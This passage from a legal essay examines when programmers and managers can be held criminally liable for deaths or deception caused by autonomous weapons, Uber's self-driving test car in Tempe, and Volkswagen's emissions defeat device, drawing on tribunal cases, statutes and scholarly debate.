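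An average error rate can also be misleading. Suppose one civilian vehicle in 200 is a lorry carrying pipes, and the drone mistakes every such lorry for a rocket launcher. The error rate is still one in 200, but the mistakes are no longer independent. If the programmer knows what causes them, and knows that the buyer will patrol the road to a pipe factory, she can be practically certain that the drone will attack the next pipe lorry. A prosecutor should therefore look for both the test scores and the engineers' notes on why the drone failed.

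In May 1995 Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, ordered rockets full of small bombs to be fired at Zagreb from about 50 kilometres away. At that range a rocket could land about a kilometre from its target. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that such a weapon could not hit a specific target in a city and convicted Martić of attacking civilians. The rockets' designers were not on trial. Martić chose Zagreb as the target, and the same rocket might have been lawful against troops in open country.

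The same is true of the drone that misidentifies 30 vehicles in 100, because there may be no civilian vehicles in an empty desert. The programmer must know, or at least expect, that somebody will fly it where civilians drive. Coco mentions the view that a person has the necessary knowledge if a system trained in one environment is used in another where it predictably fails. A programmer who trained her drone on pictures of desert roads and then helps install it for use over a city fits that description well.

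Under the Galić standard, the programmer could be guilty at a much lower error rate, but only if the risk was also unjustified. If human pilots in the same area mistake one civilian vehicle in 50 for a military one, the drone that mistakes one in 200 may save lives. Her defence would be much weaker if she released the drone when her company could have halved its error rate with a week's work.

### Software written before the war

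Suppose the programmer finished her work four years before the fighting began. A war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be linked to it. Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, two scholars of the law of war, identified this requirement as an obstacle to prosecuting developers. Rethinking SLIC, a blog on international criminal law, quotes their observation that a highly autonomous weapon may "partly or fully displace combat personnel" from their traditional roles. A programmer may then make decisions in peacetime that a soldier would once have made during the war.

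Bo answers first that programmers may write or upgrade the software during the war, in which case the problem does not arise. Many weapons will need such upgrades, since an enemy who learns how a drone recognises vehicles will start to disguise them. Bo also argues that a programmer's control continues after she has finished the code, because her decisions take effect when the weapon acts during the conflict.

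I find the second answer persuasive, although it would be simpler to say that only the attack, not the preparations, must be linked to the war. If a man hides a bomb in a school in peacetime and sets it to explode once the invasion begins, it would be absurd to acquit him because he set the timer before the war. Courts already accept that an accomplice's help may come long before the crime.

The programmer's state of mind is a more serious difficulty. The man with the bomb knew what would happen to the school, but a programmer who writes recognition software for whichever army might buy it may not know that there will be a war, let alone one in a crowded city. Winter notes that no general rule of international law forbids developing a weapon whose use would be unlawful, although treaties ban some kinds, such as biological weapons. The duty to check whether the use of a new weapon would be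 legal falls on the state, not the programmer. If the programmer learns about the attacks only after the war has begun and does nothing, a prosecutor must show that the programmer had a legal duty to act, as with the van engineer who learned of the defect after launch.

Murder under national law, unlike a war crime, does not require an armed conflict. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for their part in shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, which killed 298 people. The court accepted that they might have believed the target was a military aircraft, but this did not excuse them, because they were not lawful members of any state's armed forces and had no right to shoot down military aircraft either. On similar reasoning, a programmer who knowingly prepares a drone for an armed gang could face murder charges even if the drone kills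 the wrong person, though a programmer who works for a state's army has a better defence.

### Winter's joint criminal enterprise argument

Winter tries to avoid the high standard of Article 30 by using joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine the Yugoslavia tribunal developed in the 1999 Tadić case for people who contribute significantly to a shared criminal plan. In its extended form, a participant is also guilty of another participant's crime outside the plan if that crime was a natural and foreseeable consequence of the plan and the accused knew it might happen but went ahead. In the case of Milomir Stakić, a Bosnian Serb politician, the plan was to drive Muslims and Croats out of the Prijedor area. The local authorities used a platoon made up largely of convicted criminals to escort Muslim prisoners. The judges held that anyone who knew about this arrangement had accepted that some of the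 prisoners would probably be seriously harmed.

This standard would appeal to a prosecutor because it requires only awareness of a possible crime. Winter thinks it could apply to programmers because they take over decisions that soldiers used to make. He argues that courts should presume that programmers in the armed forces foresee unlawful attacks, since they usually know what their side is planning. Courts should presume the opposite for commercial programmers, who may have written a malware scanner with no idea that it would end up in a weapon. For defence contractors, he would leave the question to the evidence. A contractor who works inside a defence ministry is more like a military programmer than one who has never met the customer.

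His argument is convincing only if the plan itself involves a crime. Winter accepts this requirement, but says that military programmers' common purpose will probably be to prepare to fight an enemy, which is usually lawful. If an army plans a lawful offensive and has an accident with a drone, there is no criminal plan for the programmer to join. The doctrine fits much better if she helps officers plan to use armed drones to expel villagers.

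Winter also has to answer the objection that nobody can foresee what an autonomous weapon will do. He suggests that such weapons may be more predictable than soldiers, and cites AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that won 99.8 per cent of its games against other programs. But winning consistently does not make a program predictable. When AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played at least one move that astonished the professionals watching, and a drone that won every battle could likewise choose targets its programmer never expected.

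The extended form of the doctrine is also unpopular with judges and scholars. The ICC does not use it, and judges at the UN-backed tribunal for Khmer Rouge crimes in Cambodia held in 2010 that customary law did not support it. One critic joked that the initials of joint criminal enterprise stood for "just convict everybody". English courts once applied a similar rule to accomplices who foresaw a further crime, but the UK Supreme Court abandoned it in 2016 as a mistake.

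Winter turned to this doctrine partly because he thought aiding and abetting required assistance specifically directed towards a particular crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal had rejected that requirement in 2014, so ordinary aiding and abetting is more useful against developers than his article suggests.

### When only the machine has done wrong

Coco's more basic objection to Winter's argument is that even the extended form of joint criminal enterprise requires somebody to commit the further crime. He doubts that anyone can be guilty through this doctrine if the conduct is entirely the machine's, or if no human had the state of mind that the crime requires. He raises the same objection to aiding and abetting. Command responsibility also depends on crimes by human subordinates, as the tea-factory and camp cases showed.

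Suppose the officers who are expelling the villagers order a drone to attack rebel trucks, but it instead destroys a school bus, which nobody intended or expected. The officers are guilty of the expulsions, and so is the programmer who knowingly helped with them. But none of them has committed the war crime of attacking the children, so there is no further crime to charge her with. Winter recognises that a developer's guilt depends on the principal's, yet he writes that an accidental breach of the rules protecting civilians could count as the further crime. A state may be responsible for such a breach, but the breach is a war crime only if a person had the required state of mind.

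The objection does not help the programmer who deliberately miscodes the drone, because she is a principal and her liability does not depend on anyone else's crime. The same is true of a programmer who knows that her drone attacks 30 of every 100 civilian vehicles, hides the figure and installs the software for use over a town. She has the knowledge that Article 30 requires, even though the officer who trusts her is innocent.

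It also does not help a programmer who works with a guilty officer. In one of Coco's examples, a data analyst conceals a targeting system's false alarms, a software engineer overrides its safeguards, and a general authorises the strike. All three are principals if they intentionally carry out a common plan that is virtually certain to result in a crime and that would fail without any one of them. Coco also imagines an intelligence agency's engineer who writes a social media algorithm to spread posts inciting violence against a minority. If people riot in response, their crimes can support a charge of instigation against the engineer, because the rioters are human.

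If an officer recklessly sends the drone over the market after reading that it often attacks civilians, he has committed the crime on the Galić standard, and a programmer who knowingly helped him may be an accomplice. At the ICC, he has probably committed no crime unless he was virtually certain that civilians would be attacked, so there would be no crime for the programmer to aid. Coco's objection would therefore exclude many more cases at the ICC than in a court that follows Galić.

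### The dispute over the responsibility gap

Bo thinks the main gap concerns state of mind. National law punishes drivers who kill through negligence, but negligently attacking civilians is not a war crime. If judges also exclude recklessness and dolus eventualis, she argues, programmers escape responsibility "in the most expected instances of war crimes". She still warns against criminalizing too much of a programmer's work, since punishment should be a last resort.

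Paola Gaeta, an international criminal lawyer whom Coco cites, regards even the most advanced autonomous weapon as a means of warfare. If she is right, a person who launches one has acted, and it is misleading to say that the machine alone carried out the attack. This answers the claim that nobody acted, but it does not solve Bo's problem, because the person who launched the drone may not have known that it would attack a bus.

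In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) argues that autonomous weapons will inevitably cause terrible accidents, and that nobody is criminally liable if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She does not want criminal law to fill this gap. She also thinks the weapons are too useful to prohibit and may sometimes prove more humane than soldiers. Her remedy is to make states pay for "war torts", serious violations of the laws of war, even if no individual committed a crime. She compares this to how courts and legislators developed accident law when the machines of the Industrial Revolution began to injure people.

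War torts would suit the family in the pickup better than a prosecution that is likely to fail. The government that bought the drone has more money than the programmer, and the family would not have to prove what she was thinking. But Crootof's proposal depends on states accepting liability and paying, and she acknowledges that they have shown little interest in similar schemes. It would also give the programmer no personal reason to fix the drone unless the state passed the cost on to her employer. Christine Carpenter, another scholar whom Coco discusses, suggests strict liability for "ultrahazardous" attacks using AI, which would not require proof of intent or recklessness. If criminal courts applied that standard, a careful programmer could go to prison for an accident.

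Other lawyers doubt that the gap is new or as large as critics claim. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war whom Winter quotes, says that a person who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is self-evidently accountable. That is true, but it covers only programmers who intend the crimes. Kevin Jon Heller argues more convincingly that people also make deadly mistakes in war for which often nobody is criminally liable. In October 2015 an American gunship crew mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges because it found that the attack had been unintentional.

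Bo replies to Heller that comparisons of accuracy between people and autonomous weapons are flawed, and that gaps in accountability for mistakes in war are not inevitable, with or without AI. I think Heller is right that the law would be inconsistent if it excused the gunship's crew and imprisoned a programmer for the same kind of mistake. But his point supports changing the law for both as much as it supports leaving it alone. If legislators made reckless attacks on civilians a crime for crews and programmers alike, much of the accountability gap would close without a special rule for machines.

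### The weapons talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed these questions for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In 2019 the treaty's expert group on autonomous weapons agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It added that states should consider human responsibility throughout a weapon's life cycle, and that there must be accountability for developing weapons as well as using them.

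These principles exclude the defence that the drone alone was to blame, but they do not specify which human is responsible or what state of mind a court should require. They are not criminal offences, so no prosecutor could charge the programmer with breaking them. At most, they might help persuade a court that launching the drone does not automatically transfer responsibility from the programmer to the officer who launches it.

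The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for a review conference. Travers (2026) explained beforehand in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that they were to consider what could form the basis of a future instrument on autonomous weapons. Halfway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

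The conference did not agree to start negotiating a new protocol. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the experts will keep drafting rules until 2028, and that the members left it to them to recommend whether the text should be legally binding. Even a binding text would mainly place duties on states, which would then decide whether to punish individuals who broke the rules.

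A new legal duty could still matter a great deal to a programmer who can stop a weapon after its release. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* summarises an article on liability for failing to halt an unlawful attack. The article calls for a treaty obligation to keep such weapons under human control. If states adopted this obligation and wrote it into their criminal codes, a programmer who watched her drones attack civilian cars and left them running could be guilty by omission. Prosecutors could then answer her defence that she had finished the code before the war and had no legal duty to touch it again.

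## The Uber crash in Tempe: recklessness and negligence in road deaths

An engineer who builds driverless cars is easier to convict, at least in theory, than one who builds drones, because national law punishes negligent killing on the roads. Prosecutors had an early chance to test this in Tempe, Arizona, where one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road on the night of 18 March 2018.

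The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and software. The software did all the driving on a mapped route. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat alone behind the wheel and was supposed to take over in an emergency.

### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not prosecute, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The road was dry and lit, and the car was doing about 44 mph, just under the limit. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, and tracked her until it hit her.

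| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
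| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a series of new objects, each standing still or moving with the traffic. The designers had also not programmed the software to consider that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

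With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency and suppressed its own braking for one second. Uber had designed it to do this whenever avoiding a collision would require a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The pause gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and gave the driver time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began.

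After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. In Herzberg's case, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

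### Uber's choices before the crash

The Volvo had its own emergency brake that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With the emergency brake enabled, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre also tested a standard XC90 on a closed course, and the car either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed down considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system should have priority, and left the Volvo emergency brake enabled.

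Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. The group had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager.

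The NTSB's report does not name the people who made these decisions, but a prosecutor could have started looking for them with an email from Robbie Miller, an operations manager. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, reports that Miller wrote to executives five days before the crash, warning that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that several backup drivers seemed to lack proper vetting or training. He also proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). Gizmodo Australia names two of the recipients as Eric Meyhofer, the head of autonomous vehicles, and Jon Thomason, the vice-president of software.

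Neither man faced charges. The email would have helped to show that anyone who read it knew about the problems with drivers, but the reported warnings would have proved little about who understood the braking delay. Five days also left little time to retrain a workforce, although Uber could have taken the cars off the road in that time.

Uber's records would have helped the defence. From September 2016 until the crash, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Uber cars hit only a bollard and a parked car. Miller wrote that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, which is hard to reconcile with those figures unless he included cars that people were driving manually.

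### The charge against the safety driver

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, referred the case to Yavapai County because it had once taken part in a safety campaign with Uber. Jones Day (2019) quotes a letter of 4 March 2019 in which the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no further explanation. Her finding concerned the company and did not clear any of its engineers or managers, but none was charged. According to Fortune (2019), she wanted the police to investigate Vasquez further.

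Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, as *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts. The NTSB had found that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday (2023).

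In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed probation, the court could reclassify the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour. Her lawyer had asked for six months without supervision, arguing that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor answered that her only job was to watch the road. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to compare her fault with Uber's.

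The NTSB also thought that her inattention was the main cause of the crash, but it listed as contributing factors Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of drivers, and its failure to do enough about automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a machine to stop paying attention. Research shows that this tendency gets worse as the machine fails less often, so a single bored driver was a poor choice as the last safeguard.

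### An engineer who approved the braking delay

If an Arizona prosecutor charged an engineer over Herzberg's death for signing off the one-second delay, two Arizona statutes would be relevant. *13-1103. Manslaughter; classification* covers recklessly causing a death, and *13-1102. Negligent homicide; classification* covers causing one with criminal negligence. *13-105. Definitions* closely follows the Model Penal Code, so both charges require a gross deviation from how a reasonable person would act, but only manslaughter requires that the engineer was aware of the risk.

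She knew the car would delay braking for a second, since that was the purpose of the design, but she may have believed a driver would brake instead. If she approved the delay while two people still sat in each car, and nobody told her that Uber had removed one of them, she probably did not know how dangerous the delay had become. If she had seen the reports about drivers using their phones and then approved the same delay for cars with one driver, a manslaughter charge would be much more plausible.

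She also had a reason for the delay. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may cause the driver behind to run into it, and 25 of the 37 earlier incidents were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit Uber's car. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be reasonable in a system still under development, but criticised Uber for combining it with a refusal to brake merely to soften an impact. No federal standard for such systems existed. Her weakest point is the missing alarm, because warning the driver at the start of the delay would not have made the car brake for a plastic bag. (False alarms might have taught drivers to ignore it, but the company could have tested that.)

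Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. A prosecutor would want to use this result to show that the delay had been unnecessary, but it does not prove that the software could have done without the delay at 45 mph.

Causation would be difficult to prove. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. I estimate that if the software had started braking at once, but increased the braking only as fast as Uber's limits allowed, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. She might have survived that impact, but a jury could reasonably doubt it.

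Removing the limits as well as the delay makes a larger difference. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. At that rate, it would stop from 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) in just under 21 metres (*v*²/2*a* = 19.3² ÷ 18). Full braking from the first instant might have stopped the car just short of the pedestrian, though brakes need a moment to take hold. The prosecutor should charge the engineer over the whole emergency-braking design if she approved all of it. Whoever decided to disable Volvo's automatic emergency braking would be easier to connect with the death, because that system usually prevented the collision in the simulations.

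Her lawyer would argue that Vasquez broke the chain of causation, but an engineer and a driver can both cause the same death. Arizona requires proximate cause as well as "but for" cause, as the Arizona Court of Appeals said in *State v. Dominguez* (2017). In that case a man resisted arrest and an officer injured a wrist while striking him. According to Midpage, the court held that the officer's foreseeable reaction did not relieve the man of responsibility. Vasquez's inattention was foreseeable too, since Uber had already caught 18 drivers with phones. The delay was also dangerous because a driver might not take over, so Vasquez's failure to do so does not look like an unrelated event.

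Herzberg had methamphetamine in her blood and crossed where pedestrians were not allowed to. In *State v. Shumway* (1983), which *§ 6.4 HOMICIDE* summarises, the court held that a victim's own negligence is no defence to negligent homicide, although jurors may consider it when deciding whether the defendant was criminally negligent. Herzberg's conduct would not help the engineer much, because Uber trained its drivers to expect jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they met them routinely.

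The prosecutor would also have to identify her among more than a thousand employees. Arizona's accomplice statute, reprinted in Justia's *2010 Arizona Revised Statutes* (2010), makes this somewhat easier. It covers a person who helps another to plan or carry out the conduct that causes a death, if the helper has the state of mind the offence requires. The prosecutor would therefore not need to know which of three engineers typed the number into the code. But he could not convict all three by combining what one knew about the delay, another about the Volvo brake and the third about the drivers.

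I think a manslaughter charge based only on the delay would fail, and a negligent homicide charge would probably fail on causation. The case would be much stronger against somebody who knew about the delay and also knew that Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off and that a single driver was the only backup. At most companies, that person is more likely to be a senior manager than a programmer.

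### How much control a programmer keeps

Bo regards the Tempe case as typical of the habit of blaming users before programmers. She argues that programmers of cars, like those of weapons, keep control after they finish the code because they have decided how the car detects and reacts to objects. They also turn traffic law into code. A duty to drive carefully is harder to program than a speed limit, and whoever expresses "carefully" as a number, as Uber did with its braking threshold, has made a decision about other people's safety.

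Here too, Bo holds programmers responsible only for foreseeable risks within their own jobs. If a pedestrian unforeseeably falls in front of a car that is obeying every rule, the programmer is not responsible. If someone puts stickers on a road sign to make cars ignore the speed limit, responsibility depends on whether the programmer could have expected the trick and protected the car against it.

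Bo's argument relies mainly on foresight and causation, and would hold without the word "control". One objection is that it stretches that word, because a programmer in Pittsburgh could not have stopped a car in Tempe at 9.58 on a Sunday night. But homicide law does not require the defendant to be in control at the moment of death. A mechanic who knowingly fits bad brakes can be guilty of a death that happens while he is asleep.

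I find it more troubling that Bo limits responsibility to a person's own job. She suggests that the interface between car and driver falls outside a programmer's duties. But in Uber's car, the braking and the alarm depended on each other. If the braking team assumes that the interface team will warn the driver, and the interface team assumes that the car will brake, a pedestrian can die even though each team did its own job properly. Somebody has to be responsible for the combination. At Uber that would naturally have been a safety manager, but the group did not have a dedicated one.

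Bo's test could also become too broad, because every engineer can foresee that a large enough fleet will eventually kill someone. She partly avoids this by asking, at least for systems that keep learning from real traffic, whether the programmer could have foreseen the specific risk and the resulting harm. That protects an engineer who knows only that driving is dangerous, but not one who has watched the software lose track of people in the road.

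### The managers of the leather spray company

German judges dealt with divided responsibility in the leather spray case of 1990. From late 1980 the company received reports that users had developed coughs, fever and, in some cases, fluid on the lungs. At a special meeting in May 1981, the chief chemist told the company's managers that tests had found no poisonous ingredient. The managers decided to improve the warnings on the cans, continue testing, and recall the spray only if the tests revealed a real defect. The managers of two sales subsidiaries adopted the same policy. More people fell ill, and the company recalled the spray only in 1983, after the authorities had intervened.

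The Federal Court of Justice held that the trial judges could conclude that something in the spray was responsible, even though nobody had identified the substance that made people ill, because the judges had ruled out other explanations. A prosecutor could use the same reasoning against the maker of a car whose neural network nobody can explain. She would not have to show which of the software's millions of internal values caused the crash, but she would have to prove that the software did, which would be easier with fifty similar crashes than with one.

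The court also held that the managers had a duty to recall the spray because they had put a dangerous product on the market, even if they could not have known of the danger when they first sold it. Each manager had to do everything he reasonably could to bring about a recall. If each could excuse himself by pointing to the others' votes, a unanimous board could never be guilty. For injuries after the meeting, the managers were guilty of an intentional offence, not just negligence.

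Under this approach, a manager who read Miller's email and had the authority to stop the tests could not have argued in his defense that his colleagues would have refused to stop them. Arizona's prosecutors would have had more trouble, because they would first have had to find a legal duty to act. But the German ruling does not extend the managers' duty to every employee. A programmer who reported the danger and had no vote on a recall would be in a much better legal position than her managers.

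### France and Singapore

Under French law, since September 2022, a person in the driver's seat has not been criminally responsible for the manoeuvres of an approved automated system that is in control under its specified conditions of use. The protection ends if that person takes over, or fails to do so in time after a request from the system. If a death occurs while the system is driving, the manufacturer is criminally responsible if a court finds the manufacturer at fault. An earlier law applies a similar rule to tests, but makes the company that holds the permit responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also protects the person in the driver's seat.

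A French engineer usually contributes to a death only indirectly, and article 121-3 of the Penal Code protects indirect contributors from conviction for ordinary carelessness. A prosecutor must prove that the engineer deliberately broke a specific safety rule, or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a particularly grave danger of which the engineer could not have been unaware. Companies do not have this protection, so a French court could convict the manufacturer and acquit everyone who worked on the car.

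In 2017 Singapore's parliament took a more cautious approach and let the government write special rules for trials of autonomous vehicles. The rules can set aside ordinary traffic laws that assume a human driver, and they require companies to have insurance or deposit money as security. The rules do not settle in advance who is criminally liable for a death, so a prosecutor can still charge someone with the general offence of causing death by a rash or negligent act, which carries up to five years in prison for rashness and two for negligence.

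To prove negligence in Singapore, a prosecutor has to show only that the defendant failed to act as a reasonable person would have, not that the failure was a gross deviation. The engineer who approved Uber's delay would therefore be easier to convict there than in Arizona or France, although the prosecutor would still have to prove that the delay caused the death. The French system gives a victim's family a clearer defendant, while Singapore's leaves more to the prosecutor's judgement and puts individual engineers at greater risk.

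### Prosecutions since Tempe

Prosecutors have continued to charge drivers. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran a red light in California and killed two people in another car. The driver was charged with manslaughter in 2022, in what Newsday reports was thought to be the first felony case against a driver using a partly automated system. In Philadelphia, prosecutors charged a woman with homicide while driving under the influence after her Ford, with its driver-assistance system on, killed two men in March 2024.

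No prosecutor anywhere appears to have charged a developer over a death caused by a driverless car or driver-assistance system. The case against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, concerned what it told regulators about a crash. Victims have done better in the civil courts. In August 2025 a Florida jury, which did not have to find any particular engineer guilty, found Tesla one-third responsible for a woman's death in a crash with Autopilot on and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

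Three students died in March 2025 when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, China. Xiaomi said its driver-assistance system had been steering the car at 116 km/h and warned of an obstacle, and that the driver took over seconds before the impact. No charges against a Xiaomi engineer seem to have been made public.

Chinese prosecutors could charge an engineer under two articles of the Criminal Law. Article 134 punishes people who cause a serious accident by breaking safety rules in production or other work. Prosecutors often use it after deaths in mines and on building sites, and it could apply to a fatal road test in which an engineer had ignored the testing rules. For a car already on sale, they could use article 146, which covers making or selling products that do not meet safety standards. Either charge would be easier to prove against an engineer who had broken a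 written rule than against one who, like Uber's engineers, had worked on a system with few rules.

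## Volkswagen, Boeing and Cruise: misleading the safety regulator

Even an industry with few technical rules usually has a rule against lying to its regulator. Prosecutors who never charged anyone over a dangerous design have charged people with lying to the regulator, and a few engineers and managers have gone to prison for it.

Deceit is easier to prove than bad design. The offence is usually complete as soon as someone makes the false statement, so the prosecutor does not have to show that it killed anyone. Jurors do not have to decide whether a risk was worth taking or whether a reasonable engineer would have taken it. A false statement also has an author and a date, and often a written copy, while forty people may have worked on a braking system. The prosecutor must still prove that the defendant knew the statement was false, which is sometimes impossible.

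### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

American regulators test a car's exhaust on a dynamometer, a set of rollers in a laboratory, while the car follows a standard pattern of speeds. From about 2006 James Liang, an engineer in Volkswagen's diesel department, worked on an engine for the US market. When he and his colleagues realised they could not make it meet the new American emissions limits, they wrote software that recognised the test and kept emissions low during it. On the road, the software cut back many of the car's emissions controls.

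Volkswagen assigned Liang to calibrate this "defeat device" to recognise the American tests, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*. He moved to California in 2008 to help launch the cars. For years his colleagues assured regulators that the cars complied, sometimes with Liang in the room, while the team kept improving the software. After an independent study found far higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory, he helped his colleagues keep lying.

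The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty for His Role in Conspiracy* gives the charge as a single count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act. Conspiracy suits this kind of case because each member is liable for an agreement that others help to carry out, so Liang could be guilty without making the false statements himself. His code was also strong evidence of what he knew, since it is hard to think of an innocent reason to calibrate a car to recognise an emissions test. Uber's engineers, by contrast, could at least say that they delayed the brakes to avoid false alarms.

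In August 2017 Judge Sean Cox sentenced Liang to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000. Prosecutors had asked for no more than three years and $20,000, according to DW. The judge found that Liang knew about the cheating and worked to cover it up (Los Angeles Times, *Volkswagen engineer gets prison term and $200,000 fine in emissions-cheating case*, 2017).

That December, the same judge sentenced Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environment and engineering office in the United States, to 84 months in prison, more than twice as long, and a $400,000 penalty. Schmidt had not built the device, and he learned of it only in the summer of 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*. That August, on management's instructions, he met regulators twice and tried to get more diesel cars approved without telling them about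 it. The prosecutor argued that Schmidt had had several opportunities to tell the truth and that "every time he chose to lie" (Fortune, 2017).

The two men's cases differed in other ways. Liang had helped the investigators, which the judge took into account. Schmidt pleaded guilty to a second count, under the Clean Air Act, and admitted obstructing justice. Even so, Schmidt received a far heavier sentence for a few weeks of lying to regulators than Liang did for years of work on the software. Volkswagen's engineering contractor IAV also pleaded guilty and paid a $35 million fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *IAV GmbH Sentenced to Pay $35 Million Criminal Fine*.

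None of these cases required proof that the fumes had hurt anyone. Steven Barrett and colleagues at MIT and Harvard estimated in 2015 that the excess pollution had caused about 59 early deaths in the United States. A homicide prosecutor could not have used that figure, because it comes from a statistical model and nobody can identify the people who died.

### The convictions in Braunschweig

German prosecutors charged Volkswagen staff with defrauding the people who bought the cars. On 26 May 2025, after nearly four years of hearings, the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four men. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) gives their ranks and sentences, and Claims Journal (2025) names three of them.

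| Defendant | Former position | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel-engine development | 4 years 6 months in prison |
| Hanno Jelden | Head of drive electronics | 2 years 7 months in prison |
| Fourth defendant | Department head | 1 year 10 months, suspended |
| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Volkswagen brand's board member for development | 1 year 3 months, suspended |

The most senior of the four defendants received the lightest sentence. The court put the total damage at about €2.1 billion but did not hold the four equally responsible. It found each man guilty of fraud from the moment he learned of the software, according to the news agency report *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025). Hadler's sentence was longer than the prosecution had requested, and the judges placed him at the centre of events. Another defendant, the department head, had been the first Volkswagen employee to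 admit the fraud to the American authorities.

All four defendants described themselves as scapegoats. The presiding judge, Christian Schütz, partly agreed. He said that many people in a very hierarchical company had developed the engines, and that some who had played key roles had never been charged. Prosecutors had dropped other cases in return for payments, and he indicated that his court would probably not have dropped some of them. Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, was supposed to stand trial with the four, but the court separated his case because of his health. He denies responsibility.

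The verdict is still under appeal. On 24 November 2026 the same court opened the last of its large diesel trials, against six former managers and employees, with hearings scheduled until December 2028. According to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre*, prosecutors accuse them, among other things, of knowing about the device and failing in their duty to stop the company making and selling the cars. This accusation resembles the case against the leather spray managers.

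### Boeing's nose-down software

Boeing's 737 MAX tended to pitch up when its nose was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. A sensor measured the angle at which the wing met the air. If the angle was too steep while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

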